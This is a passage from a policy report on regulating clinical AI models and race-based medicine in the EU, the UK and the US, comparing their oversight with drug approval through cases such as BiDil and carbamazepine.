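Makers of AI devices do not have to meet any of these duties yet, because the European Union postponed them in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI.

| Rule | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Duties for high-risk AI in medical devices | Start August 2, 2028, a year later than planned |
| Duties for other high-risk uses, such as emergency triage | Start December 2, 2027, 16 months later than planned |
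| Permission to use race data to find and correct bias | In force since July 27, 2026 |
| Helping staff to understand AI | In force since February 2025, weakened in July 2026 |
| Telling people that they are dealing with an AI system | In force since August 2, 2026 |

The monitoring duty is in a separate chapter of the Act, whose start date the Omnibus did not move. But the duty covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define them do not yet apply, so it appears to have no effect for now.

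The European Union said it needed the delay because technical standards and national authorities were not in place on time. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real", because the same burdens will apply later. The delay also postpones protections for patients, and some devices may never have to provide them.

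If a maker has lawfully sold at least one unit of an AI device before August 2, 2028, it can keep selling that model without meeting the EU AI Act's new duties, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. For example, if an X-ray reader misses more pneumonia in Black patients, redesigning it to close the gap could subject its maker to the whole Act, even though the maker could keep selling the flawed version without complying. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 regardless, but it is unclear how many public hospitals count as authorities.

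Further changes could weaken the AI Act's duties before they start. By August 2027 the European Commission must specify where device law already protects people as much as the Act does, so that the Act's duties can be limited in those areas. Device law has no rules on training data as specific as the Act's, so there is a good case for keeping those in full.

The larger change would come from the Commission's December 2025 proposal to revise device law. It would put some software in lower classes, so fewer programs would need a certificate. It would also move medical devices to a part of the AI Act where most duties don't apply directly, and leave the Commission to write similar requirements into device law. The Omnibus made that move for machinery but not for medical devices. The proposal does not appear to have become law by early December 2026.

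### Using race data to look for bias

An auditor in Europe needs a legal reason to handle race data. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, bans the processing of data on racial or ethnic origin, with exceptions such as explicit consent, medical care, research and a substantial public interest set out in law. A hospital that wanted to audit a vendor's model by ethnicity could not be sure that any of these exceptions covered the audit. Asking patients for consent could also bias the results, just as allowing opt-outs can.

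Article 4a of the AI Act now supplies a public-interest reason. The original Act gave this permission only to providers, the organizations that develop high-risk systems. The Omnibus extended it to deployers, such as hospitals that use a system, and to AI that isn't high-risk. A hospital can therefore use it for an ordinary readmission model if the bias it is looking for could affect patients' health or amount to unlawful discrimination. The processing must be strictly necessary, and the hospital has to meet six conditions:

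- other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not do the job;
- the data have technical limits on reuse and strong security, such as codes in place of names;
- only authorized people can see them, and the hospital documents who does;
- it doesn't pass them to anyone else or let anyone else see them;
- it deletes them once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if their retention period ends;
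- it records why it needed them.

Because of the ban on sharing, hospitals can't use this permission to pool patients' records for an audit. They could still pool their counts, though a count may identify someone in a very small group. It is less clear whether a hospital could show the data to an independent auditor.

The duty to delete suits a single audit better than continuous monitoring, because fairness drift can appear after a hospital has corrected the first problem. A hospital that deletes the race labels may also be unable to work out later whom the model harmed. Deletion matters less where the hospital already holds patients' ethnicity for their care, since it can keep the original record.

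Article 4a doesn't permit race as a model input. A race-based model needs the patient's race for every estimate, which is hard to reconcile with the requirement to delete the data once the bias is corrected. Its developer would need another exception in the GDPR, probably the one for medical care. Article 4a also doesn't require anyone to look for bias in AI that isn't high-risk, as the European Union states explicitly.

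### Countries with no race to audit

A hospital that has no race data gains little from permission to process it. France's Constitutional Council ruled in 2007 that studies of diversity cannot rest on ethnic origin or race, though they can use objective facts such as place of birth. German official statistics have long recorded whether people or their parents immigrated, but not their race. Place of birth is a poor substitute for race in an audit, because it groups a Black patient born in Paris with white patients born there. Analysts also can't estimate race from names and addresses, as they do in the United States, because the method needs census tables of race that these countries don't have.

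A developer could test its model on British or American patients instead. Such a test may reveal an error caused by skin pigment, but not one caused by how French hospitals treat Black patients or keep their records.

The other option is to ask patients their race. Suppose 500 of a French hospital's 5,000 heart-failure patients return within a month, and 50 of those 500 are Black. To compare the model's sensitivity between groups, the hospital needs to know the race of only the 500 who returned, and asking them is much easier to defend as strictly necessary than asking all 5,000. With only 50 Black patients in that group, though, the hospital could detect only a large gap. No one seems to have tested whether Article 4a would let a French hospital do this, given the 2007 ruling.

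### Models that hospitals build for themselves

An EU hospital that builds a device for its own patients doesn't need a notified body's certificate. It must still meet the basic safety and performance requirements, manage quality, review its experience with the device and publish a declaration about it. It must also explain why no equivalent product on the market would meet its patients' needs equally well, and it can't transfer the device to another organization. Unlike American patients, European patients can learn about a hospital-built model from the published declaration.

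Under the AI Act, a hospital that puts its own system into service is a provider. But the Act treats a device as high-risk only if an outside body has to assess it, and devices that hospitals build for themselves don't need outside assessment. On a natural reading, a hospital's own readmission model does not have to meet the duty to use representative data, while an identical model from a vendor would have to from 2028. An emergency triage system built in-house would still have to meet the duty, because the Act lists that use separately.

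In Great Britain, medical device rules mostly cover products supplied to others, so they generally do not cover a model that a hospital builds and uses only on its own patients. In England, NHS safety standards still apply to the software and require a named clinician to oversee a record of its hazards and how the hospital controls them.

### The United Kingdom

Britain left the EU before the 2021 regulation applied, and British device rules still follow the older European ones. Northern Ireland follows the current EU regulation. Under the British rules, most stand-alone software is in class I, so its maker only has to register it with the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) and declare that it complies.

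Family doctors in England routinely use a race-based model called QRISK, which estimates heart risk from inputs that include ethnicity and neighborhood deprivation. In 2016 the MHRA investigated a coding error that had caused one record system's version of QRISK to give some patients wrong estimates. So the regulator does act on calculators, at least when someone finds a clear malfunction.

Concern about pulse oximeters led the UK government to commission the *Independent Review of Equity in Medical Devices*, which a panel led by the public-health researcher Margaret Whitehead published in March 2024. The panel also examined AI and warned of bias against women, ethnic minorities and poorer people. It advised considering equity at every stage of a device's life. For oximeters, according to Patient Safety Learning, it recommended that manufacturers test devices on the intended patients in the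 intended setting, and assess the effect on different racial groups as a condition of supplying the devices in the UK. HTN's *Department of Health and Social Care shares recommendations to support equity* (2024) reports that the panel also asked the government to fund regulators properly for the arrival of generative AI.

Ministers agreed that unfair bias can enter at any stage. The MHRA now asks anyone applying for approval of a new device to describe how they will address bias, according to Clinical Services Journal's *New action to tackle ethnic and other biases in medical devices*. This request sets no performance standard, and it can do little about software whose maker never has to apply for approval.

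New postmarket surveillance rules took effect in Great Britain on June 16, 2025, including for class I software. Makers must have a plan for collecting evidence about a device in use, report serious incidents within 15 days (sooner for deaths and urgent public-health threats), and look for rising trends. But the rules don't appear to require results by ethnic group. As with the FDA's reports, cases where a model fails to flag a patient may go unreported because they rarely look like incidents.

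### What the national commission recommended

In September 2025 the MHRA set up a commission to advise on new rules for health AI. Its chair, Alastair Denniston, is an eye doctor who helped lead the STANDING Together project on health datasets. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026) published its recommendations on September 10, after a year in which more than 12,000 people gave evidence.

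MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) proposes that a new model start under close supervision in a few places and be authorized more widely once it is shown to work there. It compares this to the "L-plates" on a learner driver's car. The commission also wants continuous monitoring, a public way to look up a device's safety record, and stronger enforcement powers.

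Two other recommendations matter more for race. The commission wants regulators to treat health equity as part of safety and performance, according to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*. A model that failed Black patients would then count as unsafe rather than only unfair. The commission also found that manufacturers place many AI tools in class I themselves, which limits regulators' understanding of the risks, and that some of these tools may need more oversight before use.

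HTN reports that 73% of respondents in the commission's research disagreed that the current framework ensures adequate safety and performance, though dissatisfied people may be more likely to respond. One principle that emerged from workshops with 78 members of the public was that AI should not result in worse care for any group.

The government accepted all 44 recommendations on October 6, 2026 (MHRA, *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI*, 2026), but none is law yet. The MHRA promised draft guidance on updates to AI devices by December 2026 and a consultation on their classification in 2027 (Healthcare Today, *Government accepts doctor-led AI use in healthcare recommendations in full*, 2026). It is also starting trials of ways to monitor devices in use. Jennifer Dixon, head of the Health Foundation, the commission's research partner, said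 the real test would be whether the NHS has the staff and systems to do this monitoring.

### One readmission score in three places

Suppose a US company sells a race-blind readmission score to hospitals in Ohio, England and France. The score uses age, blood results and earlier admissions. It flags 80% of the white patients who are later readmitted and 60% of the Black patients who are.

| | Ohio | England | France |
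|---|---|---|---|
| Before sale | Nothing in practice | The maker probably registers it as a class I device | Probably a notified body's certificate |
| Proof that it works for each racial group | None required of the maker | None required of the maker, but a public hospital must consider racial equality | None explicitly required before August 2028 |
| After sale | No federal duty on the maker to monitor it | Monitoring and incident reports | Monitoring and incident reports |
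| An unintended racial gap | HHS no longer acts on it under Title VI | May be unlawful indirect discrimination | May be unlawful indirect discrimination |

The European entries depend on what the maker says the score is for. The score is probably a device if the maker sells it to identify patients whose heart failure may worsen, but the maker can argue that device law doesn't apply if it sells the same score for planning nurses' shifts. In France, it is also uncertain whether the score needs a certificate from a notified body, because it would need one only if choosing which patients to phone counts as a decision about treatment.

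In Ohio, the federal duties fall on the hospital. The Section 1557 rule covers the score because it uses age, but HHS does not appear to have penalized anyone under that rule.

The English hospital faces the greatest risk of losing in court. Britain's Equality Act bans practices that put a racial group at a disadvantage without a good reason, even if the disadvantage is unintended. It also requires public bodies to consider how their decisions affect racial equality. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that a Welsh police force had breached this duty because it had not taken reasonable steps to check whether its facial recognition software was biased. The court did not accept the vendor's refusal to disclose its training data as an excuse. An NHS hospital that relied on the score's maker for assurance would be in a similar position. It could check the score fairly easily because the NHS records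 patients' ethnicity. But someone would have to bring a case, and no court appears to have applied the duty to a clinical prediction model.

In France the score would probably face the strictest review before sale. An EU directive of 2000 also bans indirect racial discrimination in health care, and privacy law may restrict the score too. The Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that a credit score can be an automated decision if lenders rely on it heavily. By the same reasoning, if nurses phone everyone above the cutoff, and not being called matters enough to a patient's health, the hospital might need each patient's explicit consent or a specific law authorizing the practice. But the French hospital has no record of who is Black, so neither its managers nor its patients could tell if it were breaking the discrimination law.

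## How does the oversight of clinical AI compare with that of drugs?

None of these three places requires the maker of the readmission score to show in a trial that patients do better when hospitals use it. A drug maker usually has to run several trials before it can sell its product. Race has also been a factor in drug approval, as in 2005, when the FDA approved a heart-failure drug specifically for Black patients.

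### A drug from first test to withdrawal

A company that wants to try a new drug on people must first send the FDA its laboratory and animal results and a plan for the trial. It can start after 30 days unless the agency objects. An institutional review board must also approve the trial, and participants must give informed consent, with narrow exceptions such as some emergency research. They have to know that the treatment is experimental, what its foreseeable risks are, and that they can leave at any time.

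Drug testing usually has three phases. Phase 1 looks for a safe dose in a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers. Phase 2 looks for early signs of benefit in up to a few hundred patients. Phase 3 compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients, usually assigned at random. AJMC's *Why Cutting Trial Red Tape Won't Fix Clinical Trial Design* (2026) puts the whole process at 9 to 13 years and cites the common estimate that 40–60% of drugs fail in phase 3. Those failures are a good argument for trials, because each drug had looked promising enough to justify an expensive test.

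Drug companies bear the burden of proof. Since 1962 the law has required "substantial evidence" from well-controlled studies that a drug works. The FDA traditionally wanted two such studies, though the law also allows one with other supporting evidence. If the results are inconclusive, the drug stays off the market. By contrast, a hospital can use the readmission model until someone shows that it does harm.

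The FDA approves a drug for a particular use, described in a label that the agency also approves. Doctors can prescribe the drug for other uses, but the company generally can't promote it for those uses.

After a drug is approved, its maker must report serious, unexpected reactions to the FDA within 15 days. Doctors and patients can report voluntarily. These reports have the same weakness as those for devices, so the FDA also searches insurance claims and health records covering millions of patients, including those the drug didn't harm. Since 2007, the FDA has also been able to order new studies of serious risks.

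The FDA can withdraw a drug's approval, but the process is slow if the maker resists. In 2011 it approved Makena, an injection to prevent premature birth, on condition that the maker run a second trial. In 2019 that trial, in 1,708 women, found no benefit. The maker argued that the drug might still help women at higher risk, and pointed out that 59% of the women in the first trial were Black, compared with 7% in the second. The FDA found no evidence that race explained the different results, and it withdrew the approval in April 2023.

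### BiDil, the drug approved for one race

BiDil combines two old generic drugs, hydralazine and isosorbide dinitrate, which widen blood vessels and make it easier for a weak heart to pump. In the 1980s the cardiologist Jay Cohn and the US Veterans Administration tested the combination in two trials. It looked promising against a placebo in the first, V-HeFT I, but did worse than the drug enalapril in the second. Cohn applied in 1987 for a patent on using the combination to treat heart failure in patients of any race.

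The FDA refused to approve BiDil in 1997. Most of its advisers thought the drug worked, but Cohn had not designed the trials to meet the agency's statistical standards, according to *Race in a Bottle* (2007), a Scientific American article by the legal scholar Jonathan Kahn. Cohn then broke down the old results by race. In V-HeFT I, 31% of the Black patients on the drug combination had died, compared with 44% of those on placebo. Among white patients, the figures were 42% and 44%. But only 49 Black patients had taken the combination, and about 15 of them had died. Six more deaths would have nearly erased the difference.

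Cohn obtained a second patent in 2000, this time for treating Black patients, and licensed it to NitroMed, a small company. MDedge reported that the FDA told the company a single positive trial could be enough for approval in Black patients.

The African-American Heart Failure Trial (A-HeFT) enrolled 1,050 self-identified Black patients with advanced heart failure. Researchers randomly assigned them to add either BiDil or a placebo to their usual treatment. They stopped the trial early, in July 2004, because 10.2% of the placebo group had died, compared with 6.2% of the BiDil group. *Combination of isosorbide dinitrate and hydralazine in blacks with heart failure* (2004) reports the results, which amount to a 43% lower death rate, or about one death avoided for every 25 patients treated during the trial. The share of patients hospitalized at least once for heart failure was also lower with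 BiDil, at 16.4% compared with 22.4%. Trials that stop early for benefit tend to overstate it, but few critics doubted that BiDil had helped these patients.

All nine of the FDA's outside advisers supported approving BiDil, and only two wanted a label that didn't specify Black patients, according to The Hospitalist. On June 23, 2005, the agency approved the drug for heart failure in "self-identified black patients".

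#### The missing comparison group

A-HeFT enrolled only Black patients, so it couldn't show whether BiDil works better for them than for anyone else. Two FDA officials, Robert Temple and Norman Stockbridge, defended the decision in *BiDil for heart failure in black patients* (2007). They argued that the earlier trials had shown little or no benefit in the mostly white population as a whole, and that searching for white patients who might respond would have delayed a lifesaving drug by years. The FDA estimated that testing for a modest effect would require about 16,000 white patients.

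*Flaws in the U.S. Food and Drug Administration's Rationale*, published by Ellison, Kaufman and colleagues in 2008, disputed the evidence that Black and white patients responded differently to treatment. The two groups in the earlier trials also differed in other ways, such as how many had coronary artery disease. When the original researchers adjusted for such differences, race no longer had a statistically significant effect on response. Heart-failure treatment had also changed so much since the 1980s that the old results were a poor guide to how white patients would respond to BiDil when it was added to newer drugs.

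The FDA was right to approve the drug without waiting for another trial, but it could have done so without limiting the label to one race. The cardiologist Keith Ferdinand told American Medical News (2005) that nobody had proposed such a label for statins, although most of their trials were in white patients.

#### Biology and patents

BiDil's mechanism "has not been established", according to its label, Arbor Pharmaceuticals' *Highlights of Prescribing Information* (2023). The FDA's advisers suggested that race was standing in for genetic markers, according to Pink Sheet's *NitroMed's BiDil Approved For Heart Failure In Self-Identified Black Patients*, but they had no marker to use instead. Temple told Fox News that he hoped researchers would find traits that identified people of any race who might benefit. Even NitroMed called race "an uncomfortable proxy" in Scientific American's *BiDil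 Maker NitroMed Responds to "Race In A Bottle"*.

Kahn argues that the choice to test one race was more commercial than scientific. The original patent would have expired in 2007, while the race-specific one lasted until 2020, which gave NitroMed 13 more years without competition. BiDil cost about six times as much as the two generic drugs bought separately. The company could reply that it designed the trial with the Association of Black Cardiologists, and that A-HeFT included more Black heart-failure patients than any earlier study. Both accounts can be true. The patent doesn't make the trial's results less reliable, but it gave NitroMed little reason to find out whether the drug worked for patients of other races. Sales were disappointing, and the company stopped promoting BiDil in January 2008.

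#### A partial answer in 2026

On August 30, 2026, researchers in Denmark presented H-HeFT, a trial of the same combination in 592 patients who did not identify as Black. Deaths and worsening heart failure were about as common with the drugs as with placebo, according to the European Society of Cardiology (2026). The figures for deaths alone count against the race-specific label, although the result for deaths and worsening heart failure together might seem to support it.

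| | Patients | Died on the drugs | Died on placebo | Estimated cut in the death rate (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-HeFT (2004) | 1,050, all Black | 6.2% | 10.2% | 43% (11% to 63%) |
| H-HeFT (2026) | 592, none Black | 19.4% | 24.2% | 28% (from a 49% cut to a 2% rise) |

The H-HeFT result for deaths was not statistically significant on its own, but the two trials' ranges overlap so much that they give no good evidence of a racial difference. Many of the Danish patients also stopped taking the drugs, which probably weakened any effect. An analysis of 2,101 patients that pooled both trials with V-HeFT I found a 29% lower death rate.

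The comparison is imperfect because the trials took place more than twenty years apart, in different countries and alongside different treatments. Guidelines still reserve the combination mainly for Black patients with persistent symptoms and for people who can't take certain standard drugs. Jawad Butt, who led the pooled analysis, thinks a new trial is justified but says the lack of a commercial sponsor makes one difficult, according to HCPLive's *H-ISDN Meta-Analysis Lowers Mortality in Heart Failure, With Jawad Butt, MD, PhD* (2026).

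BiDil passed a much stricter test than any race-based model described so far, but the test still didn't establish what race was a proxy for. A trial of a race-based model could have the same limitation. Suppose a hospital randomly assigns Black patients to ordinary care or to care with a race-based cancer model, and the patients in the model group do better. The trial would show that the model helps, but a race-blind model might have helped as much. To find out, the hospital would need a third group whose doctors use the best race-blind version.

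### A label that names a gene variant

The label for carbamazepine, an epilepsy drug, uses ancestry in another way. The drug can cause a rare, sometimes fatal reaction in which the skin blisters and peels. The risk is much higher in people with a gene variant called HLA-B*1502, which occurs almost entirely in people with ancestry from parts of Asia. Since 2007 doctors have been instructed on the label to test patients with such ancestry before prescribing the drug, and generally to avoid it if the test is positive.

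Here doctors use ancestry only to decide who gets a blood test, and the result guides treatment. This matters because "Asian" is a poor guide to who carries the variant. More than 15% of people carry it in Thailand and Malaysia, but under 1% do in Japan and Korea. In a Taiwanese study published in 2011, doctors tested 4,877 people who were about to start the drug and gave a different medication to the 7.7% who carried the variant. None of the others developed the reaction, though past rates suggested that about ten would have.

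A doctor can still miss a patient whose ancestry isn't obvious or whose race is wrong in the record. Testing everyone would avoid this but cost more. Still, developers can learn from the carbamazepine label that race should at most prompt someone to take a direct measurement when one exists, though none exists for BiDil.

### Who has to be in the trials

Companies have had to break down drug trial results by race in their applications since 1998, but they didn't have to enroll any particular number of people from each group. The Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act of 2022 added a requirement that makers of drugs and devices submit a diversity action plan before a pivotal trial, which is one meant to support approval. Crowell & Moring's *After Trump Executive Orders, FDA Removes Diversity Guidance From Website* explains that a plan must set enrollment goals by age, sex and race or ethnicity,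 justify them, and describe how the company will meet them. The law has little force if a company misses its goals. It doesn't let the FDA order a follow-up study for that reason, according to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Diversity Action Plans Required Under US Funding Bill*.

The requirement is still not in effect. According to AgencyIQ's *FDA pulls diversity action plan guidance, other diversity programs after executive order*, it applies only to trials that start enrolling more than 180 days after the FDA publishes final guidance. The FDA has published only a draft, in June 2024. It removed the draft from its website in January 2025, after President Trump's order against diversity programs, and restored it under a court order. The draft, *Diversity Action Plans to Improve Enrollment of Participants from Underrepresented Populations* (FDA, 2024), now carries a disclaimer in which the administration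 rejects the page. The legal deadline for a final version passed in June 2025, and the FDA does not appear to have published one as of early December 2026.

Congress has not repealed the law, and some Republicans want the FDA to carry it out. According to AJMC, the House passed a 2027 funding bill, and the accompanying report includes instructions for the agency to keep implementing the plans. Such instructions don't bind the FDA as a statute would.

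In December 2025 the FDA did finish a different guidance, *Enhancing Participation in Clinical Trials* (2025), which recommends that drug companies enroll people who resemble the patients likely to take the drug. It is voluntary and includes no request for diversity plans. The law firm King & Spalding notes in *FDA Issues New Guidance for Enhancing Participation in Drug Clinical Trials* (2025) that the guidance also doesn't explain how the FDA will decide whether a difference between racial groups is real or due to chance.

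Researchers can't answer that question with representative enrollment alone. If A-HeFT had enrolled a cross-section of Americans, about 140 of its 1,050 patients would have been Black, 70 in each arm. At the trial's actual death rates, about seven would have died on placebo and four on BiDil, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The need for larger numbers is the best defense of a trial in one racial group. To learn about a minority group, researchers have to enroll its members at well above their share of the population, whether they are testing a drug or a model.

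### When drug regulators do examine AI

Drug regulators examine an AI model when a company relies on its output to show that a drug is safe, effective or well made. The FDA set out its approach in draft guidance in January 2025. The company first states what question the model helps answer and exactly what role the model plays. It then rates the risk by how much the decision depends on the model and how bad a wrong decision would be. The FDA expects more evidence for riskier uses. The guidance doesn't cover models that only help to discover new drugs or save a company time.

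In one of the FDA's examples, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, so trial participants must stay in the hospital for a day after each dose. The company wants to use a model to pick low-risk participants who can go home. This is a high-risk use, because the model alone would make the decision and a mistake could kill someone. If the model failed to flag high-risk Black participants more often than other high-risk participants, they would be more likely to have the reaction at home, so the company would need to test the model for each racial group.

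In December 2025 the FDA accepted the first AI tool for general use in drug trials. The tool helps specialists score liver biopsies, and any company can now use it for its accepted purpose without proving again that it works. AJMC reports that the agency has also asked for comments on AI in early drug development.

The FDA would closely examine a model that sorts heart-failure patients by risk if a drug company used it to decide who needed monitoring in a trial. But a hospital can use the same model to decide which of its patients get help without any regulator having to review it first.

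### The three systems side by side

The table covers the United States and shows the usual position for each type of product.

| | Drug | AI device | Model that the FDA doesn't oversee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence before use | Trials, usually randomized, showing that patients benefit | Usually equivalence to an older device | None required |
| Consent | Trial participants must agree | Often not needed for tests on stored scans | Seldom needed for training or use |
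| Results by race | Required in the application, but often too few patients to be conclusive | The FDA can ask, but public summaries rarely include them | None required |
| Labeling | The FDA approves uses, risks and known gaps | The maker's instructions, under FDA rules | Source attributes for some tools, until December 28, 2026 |
| Changes | Major ones need FDA approval | Major ones need a new review, unless a plan already covers them | The owner can make them at any time |
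| Harm reporting | The maker must report serious, unexpected reactions | The maker must report deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions | None to the FDA in practice |
| Power to withdraw | The FDA can withdraw approval | The FDA can order a recall | The hospital or vendor decides |

BiDil's label shows how much more a doctor can learn about a drug than about clinical AI. It gives the rate of each common side effect with the drug and with placebo. Half the patients on BiDil had headaches, compared with 21% on placebo. It also states what the company doesn't know, such as whether patients over 65 respond differently. A doctor then decides whether to prescribe the drug to a particular patient. Software that applies a race-based formula usually adjusts the result before the doctor sees it.

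### Should prediction models be regulated like drugs?

Some researchers want to regulate algorithms more like drugs. In 2017 the lawyer Andrew Tutt proposed a federal agency that would approve certain algorithms before anyone could sell them. In a 2019 paper in *Science*, Ravi Parikh, Ziad Obermeyer and Amol Navathe argued for rules modeled partly on those for drugs and devices. A developer would have to show that a model improves outcomes that matter to patients, compare it with current practice, and specify what doctors should do with its predictions.

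The main argument for this is that an accurate model can fail to help patients, or can harm them. In a trial published in 2021, F. Perry Wilson and colleagues chose at random whether doctors received an automatic alert about each of 6,030 patients with sudden kidney injury at six hospitals. The alerts did not improve outcomes overall. At the two non-teaching hospitals, 15.6% of patients with alerts died, compared with 8.6% of those without. This result comes from a small subgroup and needs the same caution as Cohn's reanalysis of V-HeFT, but without random assignment nobody would have had reason to suspect a problem.

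Drug-style rules would also put the burden of proof on the people who introduce a model. If such rules had applied to the kidney multiplier in 1999, its developers would have had to show that Black patients did better with it, which they probably could not have done.

#### The objections

A drug stays the same for decades, but a vendor may update a model several times a year. If each version needed its own trial, the results would arrive after hospitals had moved on to the next version. Vendors might also leave known faults unfixed to avoid a new review, as the maker of software that reads X-rays in Europe may do under the AI Act.

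How well a model works also depends on how staff at each hospital record data and respond to its scores, whereas a pill contains the same chemicals everywhere. The new Epic sepsis model needed very different cutoffs at different sites. But the effects of drugs depend on their setting too. Much of the dispute over BiDil was about whether results from the 1980s still applied once patients were taking newer drugs. Local variation is therefore a reason to test a model in several places rather than to skip trials.

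The number of patients a trial needs is a more serious obstacle. Suppose that 25% of the patients flagged by the readmission model return to the hospital, and that phone calls would cut this to 20%. A trial would need about 1,100 flagged patients who get calls and 1,100 who don't. If the invented hospital flags 400 patients a year, the trial would take five and a half years. Ten such hospitals could finish in under seven months. To show the same benefit in Black patients alone, the ten hospitals would need 2,200 flagged Black patients. Enrolling them would take almost three years if 20% of flagged patients are Black.

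Many formulas also have no owner who could profit from a trial. NitroMed paid for A-HeFT because it held a patent, but the two generic drugs now have no such sponsor. The kidney equations are free to use, so a strict approval rule could leave hospitals with only the models that large vendors can afford to test. Doctors would then rely more on their own unaudited judgment.

The FDA would also struggle to do the work. It lost nearly 20% of its staff in 2025, according to *Rep. Mullin Calls Out Trump's Undermining of the FDA & Medical Advancements* (2026), a statement by Rep. Kevin Mullin, a Democratic critic of the cuts. Without an inventory of the models in use, nobody can say how many reviewers the agency would need. Congress would also have to act, because it has excluded some of this software from the definition of a device.

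#### Designs in between

These objections are strong against a full drug-style review of every model, but weaker against borrowing parts of drug oversight. Regulators could, for example, exempt tools such as a calculator that helps schedule cleaning staff, and require trials only where a wrong prediction can deny someone important care or where a model takes race as an input.

Trials of models can also be cheaper than trials of drugs. A hospital system introducing the readmission model at 20 clinics could randomly choose which ones start first, then compare their patients with those at clinics still waiting. The system already records the outcomes, and every clinic eventually gets the model. A review board may waive individual consent if the risk is minimal, though patients should at least be told about the trial. The trial should also include enough Black patients to report a separate result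 for them.

Developers could test models in phases like those used for drugs. A model would first run silently, then guide care at a few sites under close monitoring, and be used more widely only if patients there did well. Britain's national commission has proposed something similar. The predetermined change plans that the FDA already accepts for devices could cover updates. A minor retraining would need only a fresh audit, while a new input or a new use would need another trial.

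Methods for tracking harm from clinical AI could also borrow from drug safety. In 2021 Peter Embi, a specialist in medical data, proposed "algorithmovigilance", the continuous monitoring of health care algorithms for their effects and fairness. The FDA's search of insurance claims and health records is a better model for this than voluntary reporting.

Outside reviewers could ease the FDA's workload, and the agency is considering using them even for drugs. RAPS's *HHS and FDA propose clinical trial reforms to expedite drug development* describes a pilot in which qualified institutions would help companies develop and review plans for first trials in people. A regulator would have to assign the reviewers, because those whom vendors choose and pay would need close supervision.

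Medicare could enforce testing. It already pays for some new treatments only if patients join a study, and it sets safety conditions for nearly every American hospital. It could require hospitals to test high-stakes models through randomized rollouts and to stop using those that fail. This requirement would cover free formulas and models that hospitals build themselves, which a rule on sales would miss. Small hospitals would need help to comply, and a public body would have to pay for trials of formulas that nobody owns.
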